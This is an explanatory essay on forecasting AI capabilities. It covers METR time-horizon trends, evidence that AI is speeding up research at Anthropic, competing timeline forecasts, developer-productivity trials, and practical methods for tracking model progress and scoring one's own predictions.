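METR's November results imply an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours, so the middle trend has been the most accurate so far. The long trend was too slow and the most recent one too fast. The median panelist seems to have allowed for exponential growth but at an outdated rate, though people may have reached similar numbers in other ways. The advice to extrapolate the trend is also incomplete, because forecasters still have to decide where the trend begins.

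### Does growth bias explain the record?

Wagenaar and Timmers gave their students twenty seconds per problem. In a separate study, Timmers and Wagenaar told theirs not to use formal mathematics. Tournament forecasters have weeks and can use spreadsheets. The laboratory results are therefore good evidence of how well people judge growth at a glance, but much weaker evidence of how well tournament forecasters predict it.

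Forecasters with a strong growth bias should also underestimate computing power, one of the best-known examples of exponential growth. But an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that forecasters in an AI tournament on Metaculus expected too much growth in computing power and in the number of publications, and somewhat too much on economic measures, even though they expected too little progress on benchmarks. The analyst warns that nobody else had checked the results thoroughly. If they are right, growth bias can't be the main reason for the errors about benchmarks.

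The climate forecasts are a less direct test, because the participants had no exponential series to misread. Carbon capture had not yet begun to grow that way. But the participants were willing to imagine it growing many times over, which rules out a general habit of expecting too little from technology.

Benchmark scores also fit the theory poorly, because they can't grow exponentially for long. A score that has doubled from 5% to 10% to 20% can double only twice more before reaching its limit. Psychologists have defended cautious guesses in general on similar grounds. They argue that most real growth eventually levels off, so people who expect less than exponential growth will often be right. This defence applies to a forecaster who has to guess where on the curve a benchmark is, but not to the students of 1978, who were told that the process would continue uninhibited.

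Outdated starting values explain some of the errors more simply. They account for much of the error in the revenue forecasts, and probably for part of the error in the forecasts of METR's time horizon, since the Mythos model must have existed before METR could test it. Some people in the AI Digest survey started from a SWE-bench score of 55% after a model had reached 71.7%, although the group's forecast was still too high. A forecaster who judges the growth rate correctly can still forecast too low by starting from an old figure, because when a quantity doubles every few months, a figure four months old may be half the current one.

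The reasons forecasters wrote for their Cybench predictions suggest doubts that had little to do with growth. Some said only that the benchmark was hard, without looking at the trend. Others wrongly expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because a model that wins cybersecurity contests might attract unwelcome attention from regulators.

The best explanation for why the superforecasters underestimated AI progress is that they were cautious, which usually makes forecasts more accurate. They earned their reputation on questions where dramatic outcomes are rare, and the success of the no-change rule in 2022 shows how well such caution can work. It made their forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture more accurate than the experts'. It failed on AI benchmarks because these were changing much faster than most things people forecast. Someone with this habit would underestimate AI even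 if they understood compound growth very well.

Forecasts of AI revenue come closest to the laboratory pattern, because forecasters, like Wagenaar's participants, multiplied by too small a number. But Wagenaar's participants could have found the correct multiplier in their data, whereas AI revenue grew faster in 2025 than the trends people cited, so even a perfect extrapolation of those trends would have been too low.

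Growth bias probably matters most for people who never do the calculation. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so a reader who hears that rate and expects next year's model to be about twice as good is too low by a factor of five. Professional forecasters can do the calculation, and their errors come more from their inputs and from how much they trust the result.

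*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, so that the more accurate forecasters can be given more weight. There is little evidence so far that this works for distant questions. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views of the risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

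## What AI systems may be able to do in the coming years

The simplest forecast is that the present trend continues. In November 2026, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The table starts from 27 hours and uses a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year. In the last two rows, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% more time than the one before it in one row and 10% less in the other.

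| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 90 hours (about two weeks) | 290 hours (seven weeks) |
| 3.6 months | 270 hours (nearly seven weeks) | 2,700 hours (sixteen months) |
| 3.6 months, lengthening | 220 hours (over five weeks) | 1,100 hours (over half a year) |
| 3.6 months, shortening | 390 hours (nearly ten weeks) | 37,000 hours (over eighteen years) |

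The highest result is about four times the lowest after one year and more than a hundred times the lowest after two. A forecast for late 2027 therefore requires only that growth continues roughly as it is now, but one for late 2028 depends heavily on whether growth speeds up or slows down.

These figures are for 50% success; at 80%, the 270-hour horizon falls to about 54 hours. The calculation also assumes that going from 27 hours to 270 is no harder than going from 2.7 to 27, which nobody has measured. A horizon of 2,700 hours might be impossible to check, since timing two people on each of fifty such tasks would take 135 working years.

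Time horizons are much shorter on real assignments. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the 50% horizon of unaided agents was about two hours and 13 minutes in October 2026, and it was doubling roughly every five months. At that pace it would reach about 12 hours in October 2027 and 62 hours a year later. An agent that completes 12-hour tasks half the time is useful, but someone still has to check whether each attempt succeeded.

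### AI research done by AI

If AI progress speeds up, the most likely reason is that AI is helping to build better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing its code, which AI agents now do well. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when the time saved leads to a better model, which then saves more time in building the next one.

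From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how far this had gone at Anthropic. The company supplied training metrics, staffing data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR interviewed about 15 employees but did not try the unreleased models itself.

The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. METR's chart included unreleased models, which it could date by when most employees gained access. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval around this estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well.

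Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so part of its later speed may have been catching up.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. They based this on AECI and other evidence, including evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR reports that Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion that no obvious obstacle would stop a further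 speed-up.

Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

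### What caused the speed-up

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the causes. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

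A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain in progress can both be true. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through larger training runs and through better software, and finding better software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. Suppose that training runs and software each supplied half of past progress. To double the total while training runs grow as before, software has to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Cotra's simple model of software progress is

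software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power, tripling software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, but raises her estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first. That is close to the employees' estimate of 12, though both estimates are rough enough that the match could be luck.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that computing power for experiments has probably grown too, because a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more. In the model he uses, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. Tripling software progress with labour alone would take about 7.4 times the labour, but if the company also triples the computing power, three times the labour is enough. He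 concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training runs does not answer his objection, because experiments are a separate use of computing power.

Whether to credit AI with the extra computing power that it made worth buying is partly an accounting choice. The distinction matters for forecasting, though, because a company can run more copies of an AI researcher fairly easily, whereas it has to pay for more chips and wait for them. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year, but the recent speed-up will be harder to repeat if much of it came from extra chips.

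### What could slow progress down

Money is one limit on AI progress. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. If revenue grew eightfold every year from $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, it would reach nearly $16 trillion a year by the end of 2028, about half the size of today's US economy. Revenue growth will have to slow well before then, and so will growth in spending on computing power. Heavy use of agents is already expensive. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents in a day, which would come to nearly $6 million over a working year.

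Electricity and buildings grow more slowly still. In a survey at the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast the combined capacity of data centers that draw at least 100 megawatts. The median forecast was 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is one doubling every four and a half years. A time horizon that doubles every few months must therefore depend mostly on better software, more spending per model, and better chips, which will get more computation out of each gigawatt.

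Experiments also take time. An agent may write the code for a test in an afternoon, but the test may then have to wait for a training run. Brinsa notes that ten quick experiments can still produce nothing worth keeping. Chan and colleagues cite another obstacle, the usual difficulty of fitting new tools into an organization.

Some of the recent gain may also have been a one-time jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude Mythos Preview was ahead partly because it was a larger kind of model, trained with more computing power than the trend would predict. If so, the pace could drop back once later models return to the trend. But METR also looked at newer, unreleased models, which made a lasting change seem more plausible than a one-time jump.

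Work without clear feedback is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome, because trial-and-error training is hard to apply to it. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. According to METR's report on Anthropic, AI could not yet do major work entirely on its own in the central stages of training a model, but the company's researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

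People could also decide to slow AI development. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in an essay of September 12. But in June, according to Tom's Hardware, the company had said it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same.

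### Current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The update defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

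According to a November 2026 Nextgov/FCW article, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's goal is not a neutral forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters gave much later dates in results published in June 2026.

| Source | What it describes | Date |
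|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | AI researcher that works under human supervision | Goal: March 2028 |
| LEAP experts | AI that beats nine in ten professionals at 90% or more of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Median: by 2050 |

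Some of the spread comes from the definitions. OpenAI's researcher would still have a supervisor, so it could arrive before the one Lifland and colleagues describe. The LEAP system has to be on sale at a limited price, and most panelists have to agree that it exists. But the definitions can't explain the gap between the second row and the last. Beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating nine in ten professionals at most things, yet one group gives the harder milestone a substantial chance before 2028, while the other group's median for the easier one is 2050.

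The LEAP survey closed in May, six months before METR's assessment, and its panelists had already begun to expect more from AI. Those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their forecasts of AI's importance by 2040. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts gave level 8 a 35% chance and level 9 a 24% chance.

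The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Its April 2025 scenario put the explosion of AI ability in 2027. By August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR then published an assessment, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. That result had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

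Lifland and colleagues then forecast the date by extrapolating research skill, employees' reports of their own speed and the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. These methods are not fully independent, since most of them use data from Anthropic. The main model had also just failed badly at predicting the present. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote quickly and may have made errors. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.3, much of the revision should be undone.

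### Why some researchers expect slower change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that more capable models will suddenly transform the world. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan compares AI's likely importance with that of the industrial revolution. Both reject the picture of AI as something like a separate, highly autonomous species.

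Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of AI as a normal technology on the history of earlier technologies. Someone has to turn an invention into products, and people and organizations then have to change how they work to use them, which takes much longer than the invention. Better models don't remove those later steps. For the same reason, a disappointing model is not evidence for their view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns readers who adopted the view after GPT-5 disappointed them that they may have misunderstood it.

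In a note of September 2026, Narayanan applied the argument to AI research. Anthropic had published a chart of how much of its research work AI had automated, with 0% at the highest level. He predicts that even if AI could do every task in most office and research jobs, the change would not be sudden, because people would still do the work between those tasks. He thinks this human bottleneck also keeps people in control, and he would rather governments regulate a fully closed loop of self-improvement than limit computing power. In his own team's experiments, agents lacked creativity and judgment in open-ended research, but he gives those results little weight because developers might soon fix the faults.

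Narayanan accepts that recursive self-improvement could break the pattern, and his framework applies "unless and until" something of that kind happens. He expects jobs to change radically, with people and AI working together, and recommends learning skills that complement AI. Someone who instead rushes to make money before their skills lose all value will have wasted some of the best years for learning, if he is right. Naam is another sceptic about an explosion, as he explains in Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

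The speed-up at Anthropic counts against Narayanan's doubt that automating research tasks makes research faster, but not against his main prediction, because people there still choose what to try. The two camps disagree most about whether AI will also take over that choice. Chan and colleagues cite one early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. This is a much narrower task than setting a laboratory's direction, but it requires the kind of judgment the two camps disagree about.

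A small 2025 survey suggests what evidence might bring the camps closer to agreement. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, their medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. At the current doubling time, METR's horizon would reach a working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027. That would not quite meet the survey's condition, because METR measures horizons on well-specified tasks, but it would be a natural time to test whether AI can beat researchers at month-long open-ended projects.

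The superforecasters and experts in the same survey agreed on how fast AI will improve but disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Asking them to suppose a threefold speed-up did not close that gap.

### Expectations by field

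The trend is strongest in **software**. On Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also has each new model try to speed up the same training code. The speedup rose from roughly threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers now add about eight times as much code as in earlier years, though its *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

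If the trend continues, models at the end of 2027 will complete about half of the programming projects that take a skilled person several weeks, provided someone can fully describe the project at the start. Growth will have fallen below even the old pace of doubling every seven months if, in November 2027, the best model's time horizon is under 90 hours on tasks hard enough to measure it. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The forecast will have failed in a different way if agents at OpenAI still complete only a quarter of their assignments on the code that serves its users, because the gains on tests will not have carried over to large working systems.

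**Mathematics** has the clearest feedback of any science. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the Lean community certified the proof. If progress continues, AI is likely to help prove more famous conjectures, as well as many smaller results that no person had time to look for. Ordinary open problems are a better test than famous ones because nobody picks them after seeing which were solved. GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open Erdős problems with a budget of $300 per problem. If the best model of late 2027 can solve no more than one or two of the remaining problems on the same budget, progress on research problems will have stalled, even if competition scores keep rising.

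In laboratory sciences, AI can speed up reading, calculation and the design of experiments, but experiments still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. If the trend continues, there will be many more good hypotheses than laboratories can test. A useful measure would be the number of findings that began with an AI's suggestion and that other laboratories have since confirmed. If that number stays flat through 2028 while the suggestions multiply, a shortage of ideas was not what limited progress.

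**Computer security** resembles programming in that an attack either works or fails, so developers can train models on it by trial and error. The best score on Cybench's competition problems more than doubled in 2025. Further improvement would let models carry out longer attacks with less help. As Chan and colleagues note, defenders can use the skill of finding flaws as well as attackers can, so the effect on safety depends on whether the people who maintain a system find and repair its flaws first. Competition problems also lack active defenders, so if models keep improving on practice targets but not in exercises where people notice them and respond, the benchmark trend will have overstated the danger.

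**Office work** mixes tasks that a computer can check with tasks that depend on what a colleague said months ago. GPT-6 Astra already scores nearly three-quarters on a benchmark of desktop work. If the trend continues, most such tasks will be routine by late 2027, and agents will be able to take on work that fills several days. But OpenAI's figures suggest that unaided agents will be much less dependable on real assignments than the trend implies. Matching a month of receipts to the bank statement remains a fair test for Ruth's trade. If no model can do it reliably by December 2027, the trend will not have held for one of the parts of her job that is easiest to check.

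Employment may change more slowly than AI's abilities. In the survey of late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected people with a year's experience or less to remain about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040. Their share was 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert also gave a 5% chance that three companies with five employees or fewer would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

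**Physical work** is missing from nearly all of these measurements. METR's tasks take place on a computer, and the LEAP definition excludes physical jobs. Robots do repetitive work in factories and warehouses, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but both operate in surroundings that people have prepared or mapped. Robots learn from attempts that take real time and sometimes break things, and each additional robot has to be built. Leading models also still make mistakes about pictures of coffee mugs, and such mistakes matter more when a robot has to pick up the mug.

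Better AI could speed up robot design and improve the software that controls robots' movements, so continued progress in digital work implies some progress in robotics too. That progress would come later, and its rate can't be estimated from time horizons. A better measure to watch is how often robots succeed at ordinary chores in homes they have never been in. If that rate hardly changes through 2027 and 2028 while agents take on month-long programming projects, plumbers and programmers should use different forecasts of what AI will be able to do in their work.

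## How to keep one's own estimate up to date

A forecast for late 2027 has to start from what the best models can do now, but most people start from whatever they last saw a model do, which may be a year or two out of date. If researchers have measured the trend for a kind of task, we can estimate how far that impression is behind what the best models can do now.

### How fast an impression ages

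If time horizons double every *d* months, then over *L* months the best model's horizon grows by a factor of

2^(*L* / *d*)

| Age of the impression | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 18 months | 32 | 12 | 5.9 |
| 24 months | 102 | 28 | 11 |

Suppose Ruth's son last tried a programming agent 18 months ago, and it managed half of the jobs that would take a skilled person 30 minutes. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best agent today should manage half of the jobs that take 16 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, it should manage half of those that take about three hours.

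The right *d* is the average doubling time since the impression formed, which may differ from the latest figure. Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at 3.6 months, but over the whole period from March 2025 to November 2026 it was closer to four. At four months, an impression from June 2025 is behind by a factor of about 23. To check the formula over a shorter period, we can use a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), in which a main author of the original study estimated about sixfold growth over the previous nine months. The formula gives 5.7 with a doubling time of 3.6 months and 2.4 with seven. The same author warned that many people overstate the precision of time horizons, so a range of ten to thirty is safer to use than 23.

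These factors apply to well-specified tasks, mostly in software, and estimates of other skills go out of date at different rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from existing benchmarks in several fields. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, horizons were doubling every two to six months, which amounts to growth by a factor of 8 to 512 over 18 months. On tasks that require viewing a screen and operating a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or five to seven doublings behind. METR describes each of these results as fairly noisy.

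Some abilities have no useful doubling time. Counting the letters in "strawberry" takes a person a few seconds, so a formula based on task length could not have predicted when models would manage it. Nobody has measured a rate of improvement for work that depends on judgment. Even in programming, OpenAI's agents barely improved on real assignments during 2026 when measured at 80% reliability, so a person who needs dependable results may find that an old impression is still mostly accurate.

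### Updating on an old failure

People usually remember a particular failure rather than a time horizon. Suppose Ruth asked a model in June 2025 to find the duplicate invoices in a list of three hundred, and it missed several. If a task of this kind has a 40% chance of becoming solvable in each half-year, the chance that it is still unsolvable in December 2026, three half-years later, is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. So before Ruth tries again, there is about a 78% chance that a model can do it.

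Then she tries again. Suppose a system capable of the task succeeds in 95% of tries, and an incapable one succeeds in 10% by luck. A success is then 9.5 times as likely from a capable system, so it would raise her estimate that the system is capable from 78% to 97%. A failure is 18 times as likely from an incapable system, so it would lower her estimate from 78% to 17%. In the table, only the assumed rate changes.

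| Chance of becoming solvable per half-year | After 18 months, before a new try | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 78% | 2% |
| 20% | 49% | 90% | 5% |
| 40% | 78% | 97% | 17% |
| 60% | 94% | 99% | 45% |

Two people who watch the same failed attempt can therefore reach very different conclusions without either making a mistake. Someone who accepts the 10% rate has good reason to wait a year before trying again, while someone who accepts the 60% rate should try again that afternoon. They also disagree about whether another attempt is worthwhile, although at five minutes each it probably is in every row.

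At the 40% rate, a second failure would reduce the chance from 17% to about 1%, but only if the two tries were independent. They often aren't, so Ruth would learn more from trying a different list of invoices than from running the old one again.

The calculation also assumes that the task was unsolvable in June 2025. If there was a one-in-five chance that a better model or a second attempt would have succeeded then, the starting figure rises from 78% to 83%.

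Assuming a constant rate is a more serious problem, because tasks differ and the easy ones become solvable first. If half of Ruth's failed tasks have a 70% chance per half-year and the other half have a 10% chance, the average for the first half-year is 40%, as before. But after 18 months only 62% of them will be solvable, because most of the tasks still left are those with a 10% chance. Ruth should therefore assume a lower rate for a task the longer new models have failed at it.

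### A test of one's own

Ruth can measure the rate on her own work instead of guessing it. If she keeps ten tasks that AI currently fails, and it succeeds at four of them six months later, her estimate is 40%. With only ten tasks, the 95% interval is wide, from about 12% to 74%, but she still learns more about AI's progress in bookkeeping from this than from METR's chart.

A good personal test uses real tasks whose answers the tester already knows. Ruth can use last year's accounts, with her clients' names changed, because she has the finished version to compare with. For each task she should save the exact files and instructions and decide in advance what counts as correct, since a one-cent error in a total may be acceptable in a draft budget but not in a tax return.

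The bookkeeper needs to write down the date, the model's name, the effort setting and any tools it could use with every result. Otherwise she can't tell later whether the technology improved or she was using a different version. Each try should start in a new conversation. METR runs every task six times, but five would be enough for a bookkeeper. The invented record below shows how many of five tries succeeded.

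| Task | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a reminder to a client who pays late | 5 | 5 |
| Sort forty expenses into categories | 3 | 4 |
| Turn a year of bank statements into a spreadsheet | 0 | 5 |
| Match a month of receipts to the bank statement | 0 | 2 |
| Explain why the bank balance is $40 below the books | 0 | 0 |

The change in the second row means little, because a model that sorts the expenses correctly 60% of the time will get four or five out of five in about a third of such tests. The change in the third row means more, because a model whose success rate stayed the same would go from none to five in at most one in a thousand pairs of tests. The last row may reflect missing information rather than a lack of ability. If so, Ruth should add her notes from client calls and treat the expanded task as a new one.

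Like a saturated benchmark, the first row no longer measures progress. The tasks that models fail now are the most useful part of the test, and Ruth will have to keep adding new ones as models learn to do them. She should keep the old tasks too, in case a new version does worse on them.

It helps to choose the dates in advance, say the first week of June and of December. If Ruth tests whenever a headline impresses her or a chatbot annoys her, her mood will affect the timing. Half a year is long enough for horizons to triple at the recent pace and short enough that the record never gets very old. On each date she could run the test on the product she normally uses and on the best model she can get for one month's subscription. The gap between the two results shows how much of her disappointment comes from her choice of product.

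Five correct answers out of five on such a test are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model is safe to use unchecked. Ruth's saved instructions may also suit an old model better than a new one. She can rerun them for comparison and then try again with the best instructions she can write. The results apply only to her trade, so her nephew, who designs kitchens, would need his own list.

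### Why a sense of speed needs checking

A model could pass all of Ruth's tasks and still slow her down, because she has to explain the work and check the result. Most people judge by feel whether a tool makes them faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of such judgments in a trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

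Sixteen programmers took part. Each worked on a large open-source project (one whose code anyone can read and help improve) to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, each about two hours long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A computer then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. Because the programmers had defined the tasks before this random choice, AI could not appear to help merely by encouraging them to write more code or split one job into three.

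The programmers predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning who had read a description of the study were further off, predicting that tasks would take 39% and 38% less time, respectively.

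The programmers could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their predicted times correlated well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster than it was, though the trial did not test that explanation.

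Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI slows programmers down everywhere. The programmers they studied knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were old and very large, with much of what mattered about them not written down. A newcomer to a small project might have gained a lot from the same tools. The study also covered only the tools of February to June 2025, mainly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

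The 19% figure describes models that have long since been replaced, though people still cite it as a fact about AI. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many of the programmers used agents that could carry out a whole job. For the ten programmers from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new programmers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

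Both intervals include zero, so the figures alone would not prove a speed-up. But METR thinks the true effect was probably larger than measured, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would have taken him twenty. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

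Using the published data on the tasks that remained, TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmers' expectations were therefore somewhat informative about where AI would help, though the gain on those tasks was modest.

Self-reports from 2026 are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. Participants also estimated in retrospect that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, at the time of the trial in which programmers were slower with AI but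 felt faster. The survey participants were different people answering a different question, so their estimates may still be right, but remembering that AI helped is weak evidence that it did. Models have also improved so much since the trial that neither the slowdown it found nor the raw figures from February can replace a new measurement.

Ruth could run a small trial by listing twenty jobs, tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI for each, and timing them, including the checking. She would have to follow the coin toss, which METR's programmers had trouble doing. If her times varied as much as theirs did, she could detect only an effect larger than a factor of about 1.7 with twenty jobs. Bookkeeping is more regular than programming, so she might detect a smaller effect, but not a gain of 10%.

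### Predictions with a date and a score

Memory is as unreliable about forecasts as about speed. After an event, people easily believe they expected it. The remedy is to write down each forecast with a probability, a date and an unambiguous condition for whether it came true, and to score the forecast afterwards.

The usual scoring rule takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is

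(*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In the 2022 tournament, a forecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold at the Mathematical Olympiad would have scored 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

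The squaring gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose someone really believes that the chance is *q* but writes down *p*. The score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on what they write, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating their confidence makes the expected score worse. Small changes to the rule can remove this incentive to be honest. Becker and colleagues paid their experts according to squared error but never charged them for very bad guesses. They note that with this floor, an expert's true belief was no longer necessarily the best answer to give.

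Simple trend extrapolation is a good starting point for a forecast, because individual forecasters failed to beat it in the 2022 tournament. A sensible routine is to extrapolate the trend using the newest available figure, write down the result, and change it only for a reason that is also written down. When the outcome is known, the forecaster can check both the reason and the number.

Cotra updated her forecast in public. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, she noted that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time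 horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

In November, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours. At the current pace, that would become about 35 by the end of December, inside her original range and far below her revision. The comparison is not exact, because METR had changed its tasks and she had doubted that anyone would be able to measure such long horizons. Still, her January percentiles implied a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, which would score 0.04 if the measured figure stays below 40. Her March guess implied a chance of at least 50%, which would score 0.25 or worse.

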